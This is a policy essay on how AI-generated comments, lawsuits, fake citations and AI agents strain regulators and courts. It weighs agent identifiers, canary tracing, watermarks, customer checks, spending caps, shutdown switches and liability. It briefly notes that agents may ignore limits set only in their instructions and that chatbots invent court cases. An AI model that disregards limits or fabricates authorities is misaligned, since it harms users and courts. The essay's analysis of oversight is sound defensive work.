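The evidence of false identities is worrying but limited. According to California Environmental Voters' *Advocates Call on CA Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate*, the regulator's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, and at least three said they had not written. Three denials justify an investigation, but they don't show whether dozens or thousands of comments were false. It is also unclear how much of the text AI wrote. Planning Magazine says only that an AI platform "may have helped generate" the emails. Officials in North Carolina have reported similar denials from constituents in disputes over gas infrastructure.

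In March 2026 state lawmakers asked California's attorney general to investigate (CleanTechnica, *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*, 2026). The volume of comments may have mattered more here than it did at the FCC. Most of the board's members are local elected officials, who have reason to care how many residents object, and two changed votes would have reversed the result.

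### More people suing without a lawyer

For two decades, people without lawyers accounted for about 11% of federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. Their share reached 16.8% in fiscal year 2025, according to *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026). The number of these cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found nearly the same increase, and a share of 22.3% in the last quarter of fiscal year 2025.

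Neither study could observe who had used AI. Shah and Levy ran an AI-text detector on 200 complaints from each year, some of them written by lawyers. It flagged one of the 800 from 2019 to 2022, but 18% of those from early 2026. They also found that self-representation grew most in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where writing the complaint is a large part of the work, and hardly at all in patent or securities cases.

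Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that such detectors are unreliable and that the study ignores other causes, such as rising household debt and the federal government's retreat from enforcing consumer and civil rights law in 2025. But the study's detector flagged only one of 800 older complaints, which suggests that false alarms are rare, at least in this sample. Debt is also a weak explanation, because people who fall behind on their debts are usually defendants, and nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs. The retreat from enforcement is harder to rule out, since the largest jump came in 2025.

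Courts have more to read, whatever the cause. By the spring of 2025, self-represented cases were generating 158% more docket entries, such as motions, responses and orders, per court in their first 180 days than before ChatGPT. Part of the growth came from an increase in cases, but entries per case also rose, from 16.9 to 23.3. Lawyers' cases generated more entries too. So far, cases are not taking longer to finish.

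### A false citation in a valid claim

Suppose a restaurant owes a cook $3,000 in wages, and a lawyer would cost her more than that. A chatbot helps her write a complaint but supports one of her points with a court decision that doesn't exist. The restaurant still owes her the money, and a judge can disregard the citation and hear the claim.

The effort of drafting a complaint was an unstated limit on filings, and it kept out good claims along with bad ones. If more people like the cook now reach a court, some of the extra filings are a benefit, and a measure that only cut filings back to their old level would remove that benefit.

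The evidence is mixed on how many good claims are being filed. Shah and Levy found that outcomes hardly changed. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before AI tools spread and 63% after, while the share that settled rose from about 20% to 23%. Because there were many more cases, settlements rose from roughly 390 a quarter to more than 900. Some defendants settle weak claims to save legal costs, but many of the plaintiffs who settled presumably got something they would not have got otherwise.

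Cohen-Sasson's results are less encouraging. He found that complaints whose style resembled AI writing cited more law but did not win more often. Courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others. The share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver, a rough sign of poverty, fell from 42.3% to 35.9%, although his figures imply that the number with waivers still rose by about 30%. He argues that being heard has value even for people who lose. But the people they sue have to pay for a defence. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Levy himself says it is unclear whether people are getting more justice or only more access to a courtroom.

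### Invented citations and sanctions

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It listed 2,184 cases by 10 October 2026, of which 1,492 were American. Vaquill AI, a legal data company, counted 885 self-represented people and 587 entries involving lawyers in the American cases. Entries involving American lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

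These figures cover only what courts noticed and wrote about. Charlotin says in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database does not track all fake citations, so part of the increase may come from judges looking harder. Canadian courts and tribunals also flagged 211 non-existent cases in 111 decisions between January 2024 and March 2026, according to Law360 Canada.

Judges usually impose modest penalties. Of the 587 entries involving lawyers, 158 record a sum of money, with a median of $3,000, and 116 record a professional sanction. Some are much heavier. A federal judge in New York ended a case because of a lawyer's false citations and ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months, and said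 it might have been more lenient if they had admitted using AI when they corrected their errors.

The number of cases has kept growing despite these sanctions, though it might have grown faster without them. Sanctions should work better on lawyers, who can lose their licences, than on people who don't know that a chatbot can invent a case. Riana Pfefferkorn, quoted in Willison (2025), is not surprised that people who can't afford a lawyer depend on these tools, and calls it a scandal that the tools have failed so many of them. Sanctions also take up more of the court's time, because a judge normally has to let the person explain before imposing one.

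### Checks, charges and limits

Some judges require filers to disclose that they used AI. This burdens honest users most, and it doesn't tell the judge whether a citation is real. Florida's Supreme Court took a better approach in May 2026, when it required filers to verify in a signed statement that the authorities they cite exist, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The rule also covers a lawyer who invents a case without AI. The cook may struggle to comply if she lacks access to a legal database, and a careless filer can sign the statement without checking. The Fifth Circuit considered an AI certification rule but decided against it. Court staff can also use automated citation checkers, which don't burden the filer.

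In 2021, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal advisory body, issued recommendations on public comments. The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Management of Public Comments in a Digital Age* (2021) mentions reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from bots, and software that finds duplicates. reCAPTCHA doesn't stop comments uploaded in bulk, which the FCC accepted in 2017. Duplicate detection saves a lot of reading when thousands of people send the same letter, but AI can word every copy differently.

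Duplicate detection can also make honest campaigns look suspicious. Free Press' *Pro-Democracy Groups and Leaders Urge Federal Agencies Not to Silence Public* objects to treating real people's mass comments like fraud. The Conference suggested that agencies welcome identical comments as a single comment with many signatures, according to Next TV's *FCC Gets Federal Direction on Handling Bogus, Mass Comments*, which would partly meet this objection.

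Checking every commenter's identity would expose fakes, but it would also discourage people who have reason to stay anonymous, such as an employee criticising her own industry. An agency could check a random sample instead, as the South Coast staff did on a small scale. With 400 replies, it could estimate the share of false comments to within about five percentage points, whether it had received 20,000 or 20 million. But many people won't reply, and those who do may not be typical, which could skew the estimate.

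Fees deter people with little money more than wealthy organizations. At one cent per comment, the 19-year-old would have owed $77,000, which might well have stopped him. The broadband campaign would have owed $85,000, about 2% of what it spent. Federal courts already charge $405 to start a case, with waivers for people who can't afford it, and self-represented filings still rose. A higher fee would deter the cook before it deterred a well-funded company. It also wouldn't reduce the extra motions, because a plaintiff pays the fee only once per case.

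Courts can order people who repeatedly file baseless lawsuits to get permission before suing again. That may stop a few very active filers, but Cohen-Sasson found that 79.4% of the complaints he flagged as AI-like came from people who had not appeared in his data before. A cap on the number of motions in each case would apply to those people too, although a person without a lawyer is the least likely to know which motions are worth filing under the cap.

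Officials could also use AI themselves. Software that groups comments by argument could handle reworded copies, but the agency would still have to answer any significant point the software missed. AI use is more sensitive in court. Shah and Levy report that current guidance prohibits federal judges from drafting opinions with it. They suggest relaxing that rule or sending more of the simple cases to magistrate judges, who assist the main trial judges. AI could help judges get through more cases, but they make the same mistakes with it as lawyers do, and a few judges already appear in Charlotin's database.

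## Which of these fixes work against AI-generated harms

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks by itself, such as browsing websites, phoning people or buying goods. Someone who runs agents can break many of the laws described so far without personally writing a message or placing a call, and can start a thousand agents almost as easily as one. Lawmakers and researchers have proposed AI versions of nearly every fix that governments and companies tried on robocalls, spam and trading. Each fix depended on a condition, such as a small number of banks or a broker that every order had to pass through, and with AI that condition holds only some of the time.

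### Identifiers for AI agents

Caller authentication and traceback help when a phone company knows its customer and other companies refuse calls that nobody will vouch for. AI agents usually have nobody to vouch for them, and according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), no digital identity system yet verifies an agent or ties its actions to the authority of the person it works for.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier for each instance of an AI system, roughly each chat session or running agent. The ID could link to information such as past incidents, the company that runs the system, and any agents the instance created.

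Suppose a man tells an AI agent to run a phone scam. It creates 50 sub-agents, some at other AI companies, and they start calling people. The phone company requires an ID from each one and stores it with the call record. When victims complain, police take the ID from one call, ask the AI company which agent created that sub-agent, and follow the links back to the man's account. Chan and colleagues concede that police could perhaps do the same by tracing internet addresses, so the IDs might only save time.

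The man could avoid all this by running the agents on his own computer. The phone company could refuse to connect agents without an ID, but it would first have to tell agents from people, which gets harder as agents improve. A thief could also use someone else's ID, which might lead police to an innocent person. The researchers therefore recommend only limited trials, mainly where agents move large sums of money or contact people. They would slow agents that lack an ID rather than block them.

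*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares linking an agent to a person with registering a car. The person's name can stay private as long as someone can look it up for good reason. The paper also warns that certificates can mislead. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often did so without checking them, and one researcher found that the sites it certified were less trustworthy than those it didn't. Phone companies created much the same problem when they gave robocalls the highest attestation.

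Investigators might be able to trace agents without registering them. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes planting distinctive text, called a canary, where a harmful agent will read it. The company that runs the model can then search its records for the canary and find the account behind the agent. The simplest canaries worked almost perfectly in tests where nobody tried to evade them, and a version that survives rewording also worked when people did. But the method requires a company with records to search, and there is none when someone runs a downloaded model.

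In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) doubt that identifying the human behind an AI agent is enough, because agents make many decisions that nobody reviews. They propose "A-corps", companies that people own and AI agents run. An agent would need a digital certificate identifying its A-corp to sign a contract or spend the company's money, and the A-corp's human owner would be on record. The risk of losing the A-corp's money in a lawsuit would give its agents a reason to obey the law, but only if the A-corp had money to lose. If registering one were as cheap as starting an internet phone company, an owner could abandon it when victims sued and register another.

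Much of this work is at an early stage. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), systems for identifying agents are becoming more important, while those for detecting and remedying the harm agents do are less mature. The United States began an initiative on agent standards in February 2026 (*AI Identity*, 2026), but a standard is not binding until a law or a large customer requires it.

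### Marks on AI-made content

A related fix is to label what AI produces. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer AI generators to mark the output so that software can recognise it. Anyone who publishes a deepfake in the course of their work must disclose that it is one, with lighter rules for art and satire. These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to *Governed AI Agents in DeFi*, a blog post by the technology company Deployflow. Companies whose generators were already on the market may have had longer to comply. China has had labelling rules since September 2025.

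California's AI Transparency Act requires companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users to put a hidden mark in the images, video and audio they make, and to offer a free tool that detects it. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as one violation. A company that left a billion pictures unmarked over ten days would owe roughly $50,000, whereas charging per picture would bring the total to $5 trillion. Counting by the day avoids an absurd total, but the fine might be negligible to a large company.

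Marks can be lost, like signatures on phone calls, which disappear when a call crosses an older link. People can strip the hidden data from a file, and Chan and colleagues note that they may also be able to remove watermarks, which are woven into the content itself. Marks also don't show whether a picture is lawful. A moderator who learns from a mark that a nude picture is AI-made still doesn't know whether the woman in it consented.

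Marks that identify AI-made material should work best when nobody is trying to disguise it. Suppose 95 of every 100 AI-made pictures carry a mark, and the other five come from people who want to deceive. Viewers who have learned to look for marks may trust those five more than they would have before.

### Customer checks and closed accounts

Complaints to card networks hurt spammers because few banks would process their payments and replacing a bank took time. The most capable AI models also come from a few companies, which can see how customers use the models and can close their accounts.

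Companies that rent out computing power could also verify who their customers are. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed such know-your-customer rules for providers of large amounts of computing power in 2023. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. The department's rule could make it harder for a foreign criminal to rent a server under a false name, but it would not affect American criminals.

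Suppose an AI company discovers that a customer is using its model to write thousands of scam messages, and closes his account. If he opens another with a stolen card, a stricter identity check may catch him. If he buys access from a reseller, the AI company sees only the reseller's account. It could require resellers to check their own customers, much as the FCC wants phone companies to check the companies whose calls they accept, but a reseller who is already breaking the rules will ignore the requirement. If he downloads a model and runs it himself, he doesn't need an account, so closing accounts can't stop him.

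Payment networks are another possible gatekeeper. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, suggests that cutting agents off from payments could work as a shutdown switch. Agents would have to register before they could use the financial system, but people's own access would not change. The post argues that even imperfect enforcement could create enough friction. As with spam, cutting off payments should work on agents that buy and sell things, but not on agents that steal passwords or harass people.

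### Spending caps, rate limits and shutdown switches

Controls on trading worked best when software rejected bad orders automatically and traders could not bypass it. Controls on agents that spend money can meet both conditions. If a woman lets an agent book her travel with a card limited to $500, the bank refuses every attempt to spend more, however many the agent makes. Nobody has to work out whether the agent malfunctioned or a fraudster tricked it. The bank has to enforce the cap because an agent may ignore a limit that exists only in its instructions, leaving that limit as useless as Knight Capital's unconnected $2 million limit.

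A cap on each agent is easy to get around by using more agents. Arbel and colleagues mention Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that can direct up to 100 sub-agents. If each had its own $500 limit, together they could spend $50,000. The cap therefore has to apply to the person or company behind the agents, which requires knowing who that is.

Rate limits have the same problem, but enforcing them doesn't require judging whether a request is lawful. A limit of one request a second on a ticket website hardly affects people, but an agent may try to send hundreds. Chan and colleagues suggest separate "agent channels" with looser limits, which would give honest users a reason to send their agents there. If harmful instructions began to spread from agent to agent, the website could close that channel and stay open to people.

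Human approval is harder to rely on. In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, called it unrealistic at the speed AI agents trade, according to Finance Magnates' *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent*. A Citigroup trader clicked past 711 warnings, which suggests that approval can fail even at human speed. The Bank of England is looking into shutdown switches and circuit breakers instead. Also in 2026, Phil Venables, a former head of security at Google Cloud, compared the control of AI agents with trading.

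*Selling Spirals* (Frazier, 2024) describes a plan by the economist Albert Kyle, one of the researchers who studied the flash crash, to build a speed limit into the market. A trader would state how many shares to buy and the maximum speed of buying, and the exchange would fill the order continuously in small fractions. This would limit the damage a faulty program could do before someone noticed.

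Shutting agents down can also cause harm, as the flash crash showed when many trading systems switched off together. Gary Gensler, then head of the SEC, warned in 2023 that many financial firms might come to rely on the same AI model. Stopping that model would stop all of them at once. The economist Tyler Cowen expects firms to use different models because doing so gives them an advantage. That may be true of trading firms, but a small shop gains little from having an unusual booking agent.

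The EU's AI Act will require that a person be able to stop any AI system it classes as high-risk, such as one used in hiring. Lawmakers have postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those rules would probably not cover an ordinary shopping agent.

### Reports of AI incidents

The law on reporting child abuse material punishes companies for failing to report but not for sending unusable reports, and the result has been a flood of reports, many of them unusable. Laws on AI incidents have so far avoided a similar flood by setting a high threshold for reporting. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose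 models to report serious incidents.

A high threshold keeps the number of reports manageable, but it misses harms that are serious only in total. If an agent cheats 100,000 people out of $20 each, together they lose $2 million, but probably no single loss would meet the threshold.

A lower threshold could work if companies reported patterns instead of separate events. If a fault in a booking agent causes 10,000 wrong charges, one report could give the number of charges, the model, the cause and whether the fault continues. NCMEC does something similar when it bundles reports about the same viral material. Companies could send monthly totals for familiar problems and report immediately only when a problem is new, severe or ongoing. Agent IDs would help because they could show that complaints at five companies concern the same agent.

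An agency should also tell companies which reports proved useful, the kind of feedback that NCMEC itself often lacks.

### Who pays, and with what money

Suppose a small shop uses a sales agent that promises refunds the shop can't pay, and customers lose $2 million. The shop, which chose to use the agent, has $50,000. A software firm set up the agent and connected it to the payment system. A large developer made the underlying model and could afford to pay, but it had never heard of the shop.

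Shavell's tests give conflicting answers here, because the software firm may know most about the risk while the developer is best able to pay. If developers had to pay for everything, they would probably turn away many harmless customers, as would the bank that is liable only for clearing bad cheques. If only the shop had to pay, its customers would bear most of the loss.

New EU product liability rules treat software as a product. They are due to apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A person can claim for injury, damaged property or destroyed data without proving that the maker was careless. The rules exclude purely financial losses, so they would not help the shop's customers. They also exclude free open-source software that its makers supply outside a business.

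Compulsory insurance could cover losses that a shop can't pay, and law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed it for companies that train or deploy dangerous AI systems. If an insurer estimates a 1% chance each year of a $2 million loss, it will charge the shop a little over $20,000 a year. If it charges only $5,000 when the shop's AI agent can't promise refunds above $100, the shop has a strong reason to add that limit, which a regulator might otherwise have to require.

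However, insurers depend on losses not all happening at once. If 10,000 shops use the same model and it makes the same $2 million mistake at each of them, the claims come to $20 billion. With a bond, the government must set the amount before anyone knows how large the harm will be. Criminals will buy neither insurance nor a bond unless a company whose services they need requires proof of one.

### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

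On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, explains that attackers were using software intended for security tests, which lets AI agents search for weaknesses and exploit them. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new. The attackers combined the software with cheap open models or illegally resold access, so they are already exploiting two of the gaps in customer checks.

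Three weeks earlier, officials had said that experts were not yet seeing a rise in attacks to match the growing number of newly discovered software flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The two statements are compatible, because AI can also make old weaknesses easier to exploit.

*Double Trouble* (2026) shows that Japan's privacy regulator received fewer than 200 breach reports a month from April to June. It received 303 in September, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026), and 830 in the first 16 days of October. That is about 52 a day, five times September's rate. If each report took ten hours to handle, the spring reports would have needed about 13 full-time staff, and October's rate would need more than 100.

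These figures are a rough guide to the number of attacks. They leave out financial and telecommunications firms. Companies report within three to five days of discovering a breach, which may be long after it happened. One attack can also produce many reports. On 13 November an attack on KARTE, a service that many Japanese businesses use, caused breaches at about 2,200 companies, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). *Double Trouble* says AI probably played a part in many of the breaches, but nobody has published a count.

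In a hypothetical case, a man abroad downloads an open model, rents a server and has his agents attack 5,000 companies. At one of them, an agent finds a forgotten password and copies the customer database.

| Step | What could stop or limit it | What that would miss |
|---|---|---|
| He gets a model | checks and account closures by AI companies | downloaded models, resold access |
| He rents a server | identity checks by computing providers | his own computers, or ones he has hacked |
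| The agents try 5,000 companies | rate limits and monitoring at each company | slow or well-hidden attempts |
| One agent gets in | replacing old passwords, requiring a second login step | systems the company has forgotten |
| It copies the database | a cap on how much data one account can download | theft in small amounts |
| The company reports the breach | warnings to other possible victims | breaches nobody notices |
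| Investigators look for him | tracing, then prosecution | an anonymous attacker abroad |

An agent ID would have done little to stop the attacker, because he has no reason to present one and the forgotten password that the company left in place works without it. Liability would probably reach only the company. Holding it liable could still be useful, since it has money and could have prevented the breach.

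The steps in the middle of the table look the most promising. The NCSC says standard security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. The agents also make so many attempts that companies can detect them easily, though later tools may be harder to detect. As with email, recipients can do a great deal to protect themselves without identifying the sender.

Many small companies lack the staff to do this well, so duties on the suppliers they share may achieve more. In November, business cloud providers accounted for 52 of the 237 breach cases in a Japanese survey, up from fewer than ten a month until the summer. A rule that made KARTE's operator more secure could have protected 2,200 companies.

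### AI on the side of enforcement

Like violators, officials can automate their work. AI could read complaints, group those about the same offender and draft the paperwork, which would let an office finish more cases.

Errors grow with capacity. Suppose an agency's software checks a million messages, 10,000 of them fraudulent. It catches 95% of the frauds and wrongly flags 1% of the lawful messages.

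| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 9,500 | 500 |
| Lawful | 9,900 | 980,100 |

More than half of the flagged messages are lawful, even though the software is right about 99% of the time. If the agency fined every flagged sender automatically, it would punish thousands of innocent people. Its staff could instead spend ten minutes reviewing each flagged message, which would take about 3,200 hours, compared with nearly 167,000 hours to review all one million messages. The AI would let the same staff cover about 50 times as many messages, and a person would still decide whether to fine each sender.

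Even then, someone has to find the offender and collect the fine, and faster paperwork does little for either.

Automation also tends to suit attackers better than defenders. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* warns that defenders can't use AI the way attackers do. An attacker whose agent fails at 4,999 of 5,000 companies has still succeeded, but a hospital can't accept a defensive agent that sometimes shuts down the wrong machine. Officials face the same constraint as the hospital because they must answer for their mistakes.

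### Surveillance, small firms and appeals

Several of these fixes require companies to know more about their customers, and privacy is the most serious objection to them. If a woman's personal agent shows the same ID to her pharmacy, her bank and a political group, anyone who combines their records can track her, much as advertisers do with cookies. A government could also force an AI company to reveal who is behind an ID. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers. An ID could instead show only that a real person is responsible, while an intermediary keeps the name for cases such as a criminal investigation. The SEC made a similar choice when it removed investors' names from its trading database. Using an intermediary would reduce the privacy risk, but its records would still attract hackers.

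Small firms may be unable to afford the checks. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson cites a Mississippi law that makes social networks verify users' ages. Bluesky, a smaller rival of the big platforms, stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon said it lacked the means to comply. Exempting small firms would help them, but robocallers exploited small phone companies, and criminals could use exempt AI services in the same way. Free tools may be a better answer. Let's Encrypt provided one for website security by automating the certificates that sites need, and Chan and colleagues suggest something similar for people who run their own agents.

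Gatekeepers also make mistakes, and people who lose access to AI tools may be unable to do their jobs. They might have little remedy, like people whose email providers close their accounts. A law that requires AI companies to close accounts could also require them to give reasons and hear appeals, as the Digital Services Act does for online platforms. When the danger is immediate, a company could suspend the account at once and let the customer contest the decision afterwards.

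Rules on marking content or verifying identity can also threaten free speech, because they can apply to satirists and anonymous critics. This is a good reason to require identity checks for payments and phone calls but not for ordinary writing. The free speech concern is harder to resolve when the speech itself is the harm, as with fake comments submitted to an agency.

### The case for relying on general law

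Dickinson goes further, arguing that new technology rarely needs new law. In his account, people greet an invention with wonder, then fear it, then legislate too early. He says legislators can't foresee how the technology will develop, large companies shape the rules to suit themselves, and agencies find the rules hard to change later. He prefers the general law of fraud, injury and contract, which courts can apply to any technology.

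Some of the history supports him. The 1991 robocall law defined an autodialer so narrowly that it did not cover later equipment, while its broad phrase "artificial or prerecorded voice" seems to cover AI voices, which nobody had imagined. When the SEC proposed a rule in 2023 on firms' use of predictive software, members of Congress objected that its definition would cover spreadsheets. Three legal scholars thought existing law might already address much of the problem, as Frazier reports. Filters and card networks did more against spam than the CAN-SPAM Act did.

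But general law is usually enforced one case at a time. Robocall scams were already fraud, and the attacker in the example above is already committing a crime. Courts can rule that an act is wrong but may be unable to find the person who did it or hear a million claims about it. They also act after the harm, whereas a broker's order limit has to be in place beforehand. Some brokers didn't install such limits until the SEC required them.

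Dickinson's objections apply most strongly to laws that ban a particular tool or define a technology in detail. The NCSC named six attack frameworks in November and added that "different tools come and go", so a ban on those six could soon be out of date. A duty to secure customers' data, or to stop serving a known attacker, would still apply as tools change.
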